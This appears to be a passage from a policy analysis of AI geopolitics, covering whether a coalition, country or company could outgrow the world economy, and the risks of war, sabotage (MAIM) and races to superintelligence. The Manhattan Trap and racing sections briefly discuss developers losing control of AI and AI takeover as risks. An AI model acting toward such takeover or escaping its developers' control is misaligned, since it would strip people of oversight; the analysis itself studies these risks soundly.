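The argument that a coalition would be further ahead is weaker. If the United States had 72% of the world's computing power and added the 18% held by all other countries except China, it would have 1.25 times as much. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, that gain equals about two months of growth. Allies could contribute more by refusing to supply China, which they can do without a joint project.

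### Objections about speed, leaks and American willingness

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as an example of fast diplomacy. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the founding countries signed interim agreements two years later. However, at the current doubling rate, AI time horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years. Under another proposal in Forethought's series, the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed set thresholds, while countries drafted treaties. A month would be enough only if they had already agreed on most of the text.

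Data centres abroad protect allies from an American takeover, but each is another place where a spy could steal the weights. If five countries each held a complete copy of the model, and each copy had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 23%. The Manhattan Project had this problem too, since the spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission.

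One reply to this objection, from a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, is that the project could require strict security from every member and contractor. Member countries would also have less reason to develop frontier models themselves and publish the weights. This would reduce leaks from members' own projects, but it wouldn't make the shared project easier to guard.

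The biggest obstacle is that the United States may not be willing to share. It joined Intelsat without much pressure from its allies, because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and didn't want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 more percentage points, which required at least some European support. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

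Both sides had expected American dominance in satellites to decline, so the United States gave up later influence in return for early control. AGI could instead increase American dominance, and Forethought recognises that this would make the United States less willing to accept such a bargain. The draft treaty schedules the permanent negotiations for the years just after AGI, when the United States might need its allies least.

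Forethought lists shared costs, allied researchers and first claim on new chips among the benefits for the United States. But the United States is already seeking a secure chip supply through Pax Silica, without giving anyone a vote. It also cut off its allies in June and didn't sign the Paris Call. Forethought thinks governments would accept much larger concessions if they believed an intelligence explosion was close. This is plausible for the allies, who would fear being left powerless, but the same belief could make American leaders more determined to keep control.

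Since writing Forethought's proposal, its author has become more hesitant about it. One reason is that they now think a software-only intelligence explosion is more likely to be fairly mild. Another is that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

### When a bloc's lead is really joint

A bloc's lead is joint if the allies would keep most of it after the leading country stopped sharing. The next table shows how many months behind the United States the allies would be after a cut-off, assuming that they started level, that open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, and that allied teams would advance half as fast as American ones.

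| What the allies have at the cut-off | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only internet access, so they switch to open-weight models | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The weights and enough chips to run them | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| The weights, chips and teams able to train successors | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

A copy of the weights keeps the allies ahead of the best open-weight model for only four months, while having their own teams keeps them ahead for eight. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights during a takeoff, the open-weight option in the first row would no longer be available, and the allies' teams would matter much more.

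These questions help to judge any proposed arrangement:

- Could the allies keep running the newest model if Washington ordered American companies to cut them off?
- Do enough of their own engineers know how to train its successor?
- Could they stop the United States from using the model in a way they had voted against?
- Would breaking the agreement hurt the United States before the takeoff was over?

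In December 2026, the answer to the first three questions is no. The fourth depends on how long the takeoff lasts, since the allies' main threat is to withhold equipment and memory for future chips. Forethought's plan would improve all four answers, but only if the allies owned the foreign half of the chips and had their own engineers inside the contractors' training teams. The plan would place chips in allied countries, but the draft treaty has no provision on who trains the engineers.

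## Estimating whether a country or a company could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew until everyone else's was tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson examines this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, leaving aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could do it, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks a single company might also do it, though this is less likely.

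### Growth that widens a lead

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If output *Y* grows at a constant rate *g*, then

d*Y*/d*t* = *gY*

and two countries with the same *g* keep the same ratio forever. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A simple equation with this kind of feedback is

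d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*²

where *a* is a constant. The growth rate is now *aY*, so it rises with output. A country that starts with an output of *Y*₀ has an output of *Y*₀/(1 − *aY*₀*t*) after time *t*. Davidson's charts use the same equation.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. If *a* is 0.02 a year, the larger one grows at 4% a year at first and the smaller one at 2%.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
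|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 22.5 (or 0.45/*a*) | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 2 |

In this toy model, the larger country's output becomes infinite after 25 years, so the model must fail before then. It also makes growth depend only on size, so a large poor country would always grow faster than a small rich one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

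The smaller country in the table follows the same path as the larger one, always 25 years behind. The ratio of their outputs rises because the larger country grows by a larger factor in each successive 25-year period. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for the leader to produce over 99% of the total. For example, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. Once both economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the follower's.

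### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

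A bare majority is enough in the toy model, but only after an enormous amount of growth. If the leader and the rest of the world form two separate blocs, and the leader starts with a share *s*, its output must multiply by

8 / (*s*/(1 − *s*) − 1)

before it has 90% of the total.

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
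| 70% | 6-fold |

A leader that starts at 51% could easily run into physical limits, or lose its secrets, before its output had grown 196-fold.

Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States well past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Davidson applies the same eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 8/11 of world output, or about 73%. The same calculation takes China from 20% to 67%.

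The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with Britain is weak evidence. Britain's rise took four centuries and began long before the industrial revolution. At the start, Britain could also trade with an outside economy 99 times its size, while the United States would have one only three times its size.

The United States would reach half of world output by tripling the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's, rather than increasing it eightfold. If its economy grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 10%, this would take about six and a half years. That is far longer than its present AI lead of four to eight months, so other countries would have to keep growing slowly for years after they had AI as good as America's today. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they wouldn't have to wait.

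### The cost of cutting off trade

No country can make everything it needs to keep growing. To make its own advanced chips, for example, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very damaging, and imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. If the United States had been producing more than half of world output, it would still be doing so. It could use the threat of ending trade to negotiate favourable terms, or it could reduce its dependence gradually and accept slower growth for a while. He thinks it would soon make up the loss, because its economy would be doubling every year or faster.

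This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the United States produced 60% of world output and its output fell to a third of its former level, while the rest of the world's fell only to half, each side would be left with 20% of the original world total, and the United States would no longer have a majority. Countries with a monopoly on an essential product could also hold out for a large share of the profits. In a later exchange, Davidson suggested that ASML might wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer.

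### How quickly others copy

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection, because followers can adopt technology that the leader had to discover.

Suppose two economies are otherwise equal, both double every *d* months, and the follower copies each advance after *c* months. The leader's output is then 2^(*c*/*d*) times the follower's, and the ratio stays constant. To produce 90% of their combined output, the leader needs a ratio of 9, so the copying delay must be at least 3.2 doubling times.

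| Doubling time of the economy | Copying delay needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 3 months | 9.5 months |
| 1 month | 3.2 months |
| 1 week | 22 days |

DeepSeek took about four months to reproduce OpenAI's o1. If every technology spread that fast, the leader's economy would have to double about every five weeks to outgrow the rest of the world. Machines and factories usually take longer to copy than a training method, so the leader wouldn't need to grow that fast.

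American companies would also have strong reasons to help the rest of the world keep up. AI is worth more when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. Each sale would make both sides richer, but it would also reduce the American share of future output by spreading the technology.

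A country whose AI companies are closely matched is therefore less likely to outgrow the world than one with a single dominant company, unless its government restricts what all of them can sell. Davidson doubts that the United States would normally do this, because it would make Americans poorer and exclude other democracies. He thinks a group that had seized power might do it, but he considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls so that together they outgrow authoritarian countries.

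Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, German engineers without similar AI would still need months or years to take apart a new product, which would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson answered that the Germans would also have AI, from either competing American companies or a Chinese developer six months behind. Kokotajlo expected AI that far behind to be around 100 times slower at research in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*. Davidson conceded that this might be too slow, but thought followers could still catch up if the software race levelled off while factories went on growing for years. They mostly disagree about whether the AI lead would outlast the industrial growth it started.

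### Whether a bloc would hold together

A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why members might join anyway. Some might accept the risk, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He is more persuaded by the idea that a shared ideology, such as democracy, could unite members against outsiders without turning them against each other. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

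America's allies would have more to fear than the 51 people, who don't know which of them would be left out next. If the United States came to produce more than half of the bloc's output, it could outgrow its allies without anyone else's help. This risk gives allies another reason to insist on owning chips and training their own engineers.

### Turning an AI lead into factories

Economic dominance requires machines, buildings and energy as well as AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide this physical transformation into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human workers, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

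Early growth would probably be slower. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with heavy regulation. Davidson also estimates about a year for the period just after AGI. Neither estimate shows that anyone would organise an economy for growth in this way.

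The country with the best AI might not be the one that outgrows the rest of the world. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states could reach AGI after their rivals and still come out ahead in industry, because they may find it easier to build quickly on a large scale. Suppose the United States starts building self-copying factories eight months before China, but American factories double every 12 months and Chinese ones every nine. If both start with the same number of factories, China catches up 32 months after the United States began. These doubling times are invented, but they show how a small difference in industrial growth can cancel an AI lead.

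An economic lead might also disappear once technology reached its limits and the followers caught up. Davidson argues that a leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources nobody owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, unless being first let it take nearly all of them.

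### RAND's conditions for a decisive economic advantage

Davidson's model starts with one economy larger than the other. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary head start in AI is enough for a leader to pull away permanently. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time.

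His model has two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and fast investment, let *x* be the gap in the quality of AI and *z* the gap in how widely each bloc uses it. After the head start ends,

d*x*/d*t* = −*ux* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *vz*

where *u* and *v* are the rates at which the gaps would close by themselves, *β* is how much wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how much better technology increases use. With *v* positive, the gaps grow without limit if *βρ* is greater than *uv*.

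If *u* and *v* are both 0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself, and *uv* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01, which is less than *uv*, so the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, *βρ* is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though each gap would shrink by itself. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up its own improvement, which makes *u* negative, and the leader always pulls away.

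A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can protect its lead. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, it can use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameter values. The follower caught up in about 21% of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. These shares are not probabilities, because he drew *u* evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values already assume an intelligence explosion, and 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from simulations that assumed one. He also says there is no precedent from which to estimate *β* and *ρ*.

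The comparisons between simulations are more informative. Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 hardly changed how often the follower caught up, though it made the largest gaps more common. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the strength of the feedback, which is therefore more important to measure than the number of months between two countries. The length of the lead mostly affects how large the gap becomes.

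The follower's options also depend on what causes the gap. Sytsma tested a policy that restricts the leader's computing power and hardware investment, starting when the leader already had five times the follower's income. At medium strength, the policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% with one. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

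The model leaves out trade between the blocs and treats each bloc as a single actor. It therefore can't show whether competing companies would sell the leader's advantage abroad, which is Davidson's main worry.

### Whether one company could do it

Davidson describes two steps by which a company might outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by automating its research before anyone else and keep by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

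The company would next need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Davidson values the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can copy itself and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To exceed $400 trillion in that time, the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

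If American capital is proportional to American output, the United States has about $100 trillion of capital and the rest of the world has $300 trillion. The United States would need only 1.6 doublings to match the rest of the world, compared with 8.6 for the company.

| Doubling time of capital | Company starting with $1 trillion | United States starting with $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 months | 11 days |
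| 1 month | 8.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 4.8 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 1.6 years |

These times are too short if the rest of the world's capital grows as well. They also understate how long the United States would need, because most of its capital is things like houses and roads, which can't make copies of themselves. But the difference between the columns is large enough that it would remain after both corrections. With a doubling time of one year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. Davidson later decided that the relevant AI was the kind that would exist after a software intelligence explosion. Such AI could speed up physical growth and make the company's chances better than he had first thought.

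The company and the country differ in other ways too:

| | Leading company | Leading country |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | At most about 0.25% of the world's capital | About 25% of world output, for the United States |
| Factories and energy | It must buy, build or rent them, often from suppliers who can demand a share of the profits | It already has many at home, though most of the world's are abroad |
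| Power to block exports | It can refuse to sell its own technology, but can't stop its rivals from selling theirs | It can ban exports by every company on its territory |
| Unity | One management decides what to sell | Several companies compete for foreign customers |
| Taxation and seizure | Its own government can tax or seize it, and foreign governments can tax its factories abroad | No government is above it, but foreign governments can tax or seize its companies' factories abroad |

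A company's one clear advantage over a country is unity. It can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government has to force its companies to refuse. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson added that if no single company outgrows the world, it isn't obvious why a country would. American companies would gain as much from working with ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan as from working with each other, so the winning group of companies would be exclusively American only if the government required it.

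If a company outgrew the rest of the world using factories in the United States, its output would count toward American GDP, so the United States would also outgrow the rest of the world by that measure, but the government might no longer be able to tax the company or give it orders.

### Keeping a lead through a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could become dominant even if AI advanced gradually. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world during the industrial era. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads that long are fairly common, and a company might be able to keep its discoveries secret for a few years.

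Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a serious mistake he later found in his argument: he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret discoveries is three years ahead of a rival that makes 100 a year. If public research helps the rival make 1,000 a year, the same 300 discoveries are worth less than four months. A leader that produces only a small part of the world's progress therefore loses some of its lead as everyone speeds up. If every project kept everything secret, the lead would stay the same length.

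Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress shortens the lead needed for dominance. He thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead, though he gives no calculation for that figure. He expects such a company to gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism, both made far more effective by AI, rather than by fighting it. Kokotajlo had started from Paul Christiano's picture of gradual progress. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not agree that a company could.

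The correction favours countries over companies. Suppose three American companies each make 30% of the important discoveries, and their discoveries spread among the three but not abroad. Each company gets two thirds of its new knowledge from its domestic rivals, so none can keep a long lead over the others. Foreign companies have only the remaining 10% of discoveries to use, so the American lead over them can last.

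### Military advantage before economic dominance

A country might not need half of world output if it could win by force first. Kokotajlo argued in his reply to Davidson that if technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead in military technology would be like a 50-year lead at the usual pace. Even a country as small as Israel might then defeat the United States. He admitted the example was unlikely, because the United States has so much more computing power that it would probably catch up quickly. The example also assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the small country while it is still weak.

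Having twice a rival's output is a sign of military superiority only if the extra output comes from better technology. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a twofold lead in output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance, apparently because economies usually take 30 years to double. By that reasoning, the United States, with eight times Britain's output, would be 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. It plainly isn't, and much of the difference in output comes from its larger population.

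### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project gained an overwhelming lead before economic growth had time to make a difference. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions its AI followed, and its governing board would probably have the final say. If the AI quickly became superintelligent, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended that.

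Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world than a government or group of governments. The company's own government starts with far more power and can monitor the company's work or take the company over. A government project has only foreign opponents, who could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless they received the model weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to oppose.

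The argument about companies depends on the government being able to notice a takeoff inside one. Forethought expects that a government that did intervene would act hastily and without involving its allies. The company's lead would then become a national lead before anyone had decided how to govern it.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

| Assumption | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
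| Growth speeds up as output rises | A larger economy pulls away | The ratio between economies stays roughly the same |
| Copying takes more than about three doublings of the economy | The leader can reach 90% of output | Followers stay too close |
| The leader's companies don't sell their best technology abroad | The country keeps the gains | Much of the growth happens wherever the factories are |
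| Physical capital can double in about a month | A company with a nine-month monopoly could succeed | Only a country or bloc has a realistic chance |
| The host government fails to intervene | The company keeps control | The state takes over the company's lead |

Growth estimates for the first years after AGI suggest that a country is more likely than a company to outgrow the rest of the world, and that a bloc is more likely than either. If the economy doubles about once a year, a company would need to keep its monopoly far longer than any AI developer has kept a lead. A country would have to keep its technology from being copied for more than three years and also get past half of world output. A bloc of the United States and its allies already produces more than half of world output, and together its members control the supply of advanced chips. Its weakness is that every member would have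 to refuse profitable sales for years.

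## Comparing the security risks of a national lead and a company lead

A lead in AI could cause a war or a coup long before it made anyone economically dominant. The form each danger takes depends on whether a company or a country holds the lead.

| | A company leads | A country leads |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | It has none of its own | It already has an army, and perhaps nuclear weapons |
| Legal and electoral limits | Its government can regulate, prosecute or seize it, but the public can't vote its executives out | Courts, legislatures and elections limit a democratic government, but no higher authority does |
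| Visibility to rivals | Products, investors and departing staff reveal a lot, though unreleased models stay hidden | Budgets and power use reveal a large state project, though secrecy laws hide its results |
| Ability to sign treaties | It can sign only contracts and voluntary pledges | It can sign treaties and make its companies obey them |
| People who must cooperate in a dangerous decision | A few executives and enough of the staff | Officials, soldiers and often the legislature |

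The same lead in AI becomes dangerous sooner if a government holds it than if a company does, because a government can put better AI into an army it already has. A company would have to build weapons, hack into someone else's, or tamper with the systems it sells to the military.

A company can make promises faster than a government can, but its promises apply to fewer companies. A chief executive can sign a pledge like the Paris Call in an afternoon, and it doesn't bind the company's competitors. A treaty signed by the United States needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, but Congress can then apply it to every company in the country.

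### When foreign governments expect a state takeover

A company's lead should worry foreign governments less than a state's, but only if they believe the company will keep control of its AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives several reasons they might doubt this. The US government could buy the company's AI or become more closely involved in developing it. Rivals may also see close ties between the company and the government where few exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

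Events in 2026 support the same view. A Chinese official who saw Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models within hours could reasonably assume that Washington could also seize them. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use does little to reassure a rival, because the government punished the company afterward.

A company lead that everyone expects the state to take over can be harder to manage than an openly national one. Foreign governments fear what the American military will do with the AI, but the company can't make promises on the military's behalf, and the government may refuse to negotiate over a system it doesn't own. Rivals might also decide to act before the state takes control, while the models are still in less secure buildings.

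Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that the penalty for breaking such a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may look large today but trivial to a country about to dominate the world. Another is that a president who means the promise may change their mind or leave office.

Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent a war, because rivals can't be sure they are in danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance is 12.5%. If American promises cut the last figure to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%, which might not justify a war.

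Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how an AI behaves. A company could do this without waiting for its government, but a government that seized the weights could train the model to behave differently.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, set out the argument with the United States as the leader:

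1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals.
2. China would rather risk a war than let this happen, so it would threaten to sabotage the American project. It might start by secretly disrupting training runs and go as far as attacking data centres.
3. The United States would rather accept limits on AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back, and neither attacks.

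*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by those who proposed MAIM, urges the United States to warn that it will retaliate against destabilising projects, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also recommends reducing the damage from any sabotage, for instance by building data centres far from cities.

The argument is about states, but in the United States the attacker's targets would belong to companies. A company can't threaten to strike back, so its safety depends on whether its government would treat an attack on it as an attack on the country. If several companies share the lead, the attacker also has to stop all of them. Suppose there are three, and sabotage has an independent 60% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. A single national project with the same defences would have a 60% chance of being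 stopped, so it would need much better defences to be as hard to stop.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

MAIM works only if each country can tell what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can recognise a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to react, and in the United States foreign spies would have to watch many separate companies.

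False alarms could be as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose 5% of a rival's large data centre projects are secret attempts to build superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones on average, so a government that acted on every alarm would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

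Even perfect information wouldn't settle when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. A commenter on their article proposes attacking once thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research, and argues that this stage would probably last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. But research may become automated gradually, as is already happening at Anthropic, without reaching an obvious threshold.

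MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the related assumption that other countries can detect and interrupt AI development at some level of capability, and that doing so would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Sabotage might only cause a delay, since a developer can repair a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

An attack could also start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than war, and if American leaders expected that, they would ignore its threats of sabotage. They could also discourage sabotage by protecting data centres and promising massive retaliation.

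Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This is a good reason to expect some sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect the sabotage to deter anyone. States already spy on and hack one another without agreeing on when to stop.

### How likely a preventive war is

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects its rival to become too strong to resist later. Patell and Guest report that experts disagree greatly about the risk of such a war over AI, with the MAIM paper expressing some of the greatest concern and researchers at RAND some of the least.

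*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives arguments for and against expecting an AI race to lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. A race could also raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, leads to war.

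*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence might not carry over to AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability *π* of disarming the enemy. It costs *I* to launch and leads to damage *D* if it fails. The attacker breaks even if victory is worth

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, victory has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike if the chance of success, *π*, is 90%, and 910 if it is 10%. Countries hide missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate after a strike, which keeps *π* low enough that attacking isn't worthwhile and waiting is safe. The paper argues that a country that loses the AI race would have no way to retaliate, which makes waiting dangerous.

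This conclusion depends on AI being able to neutralise nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. But a country might attack because it wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

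A preventive war over a company's lead seems less likely than one over a national project. Attacking a data centre that mostly serves ordinary customers would look unprovoked, while a government that announced a race to superintelligence would give its rivals a reason to attack and a way to justify it. The difference shrinks if rivals expect the state to take over the company.

### The Manhattan Trap

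*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts with two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both are true, racing is self-defeating for three reasons.

The first risk is war. A state can avoid provoking an attack if its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then they aren't racing and it has no reason to race either. It could try to hide its project, but the project would use too much power and equipment to stay secret. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. The leader also loses its lead if spies can steal its AI, but preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack.

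The second risk is that developers lose control of their own AI, which would threaten them too if it could defeat every army. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. A race also draws people and money away from that work.

The third risk is concentration of power. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies could probably overpower their own country's institutions too, so a race meant to protect democracy might end it.

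These reasons apply to a race between companies to different degrees:

| Danger | Race between countries | Race between companies in one country |
|---|---|---|
| War | Applies fully | The companies won't fight each other, but a foreign government might attack them |
| Loss of control | Applies fully, and no authority can impose safety rules on both sides | Applies fully, and the race is closer, but the government can impose rules on every company |
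| Concentration of power | The winning government already has an army | Applies if one company gets far ahead, but much less if they stay level |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how supporters of racing see the same choice. To them it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice, even though both sides would be better off if neither raced. The two papers illustrate a country's payoffs with these numbers:

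| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| The country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better if 10*p* is more than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* only has to be above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough. The exact numbers are arbitrary, so the disagreement is about whether racing alone is better or worse than mutual restraint.

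Companies are probably in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because they earn money from being ahead long before anyone builds superintelligence. But a government can change their payoffs by penalizing racing. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did. Nobody can impose such a penalty on both China and the United States, so they would have to negotiate an agreement and verify each other's compliance.

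An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how difficult an agreement not to build superintelligence could be. If the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, it will choose to build. An agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think verification could work, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because the companies that sell AI to the public are also automating AI research.

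### Whether democracies must lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and fears that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He argues that if democracies had a healthy lead, they could use part of it to slow down and make their AI safe, then negotiate safety rules with China from a position of strength.

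Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further arguments for racing before they reject it. One is that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it sooner. Another is that safety researchers may need access to very capable systems, both to study them and to get their help, so slowing AI down could also slow safety research.

They object that racing increases several risks, including AI takeover, preventive war and misuse by the winner. The winner might also not gain complete dominance. Racing could make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. An American race would also make a Chinese one more likely.

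Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner more directly. They doubt that China would refrain from attacking if the United States were about to reach superintelligence first, or that the United States could later force China to accept its rules without intolerable losses. They also note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers aren't independent.

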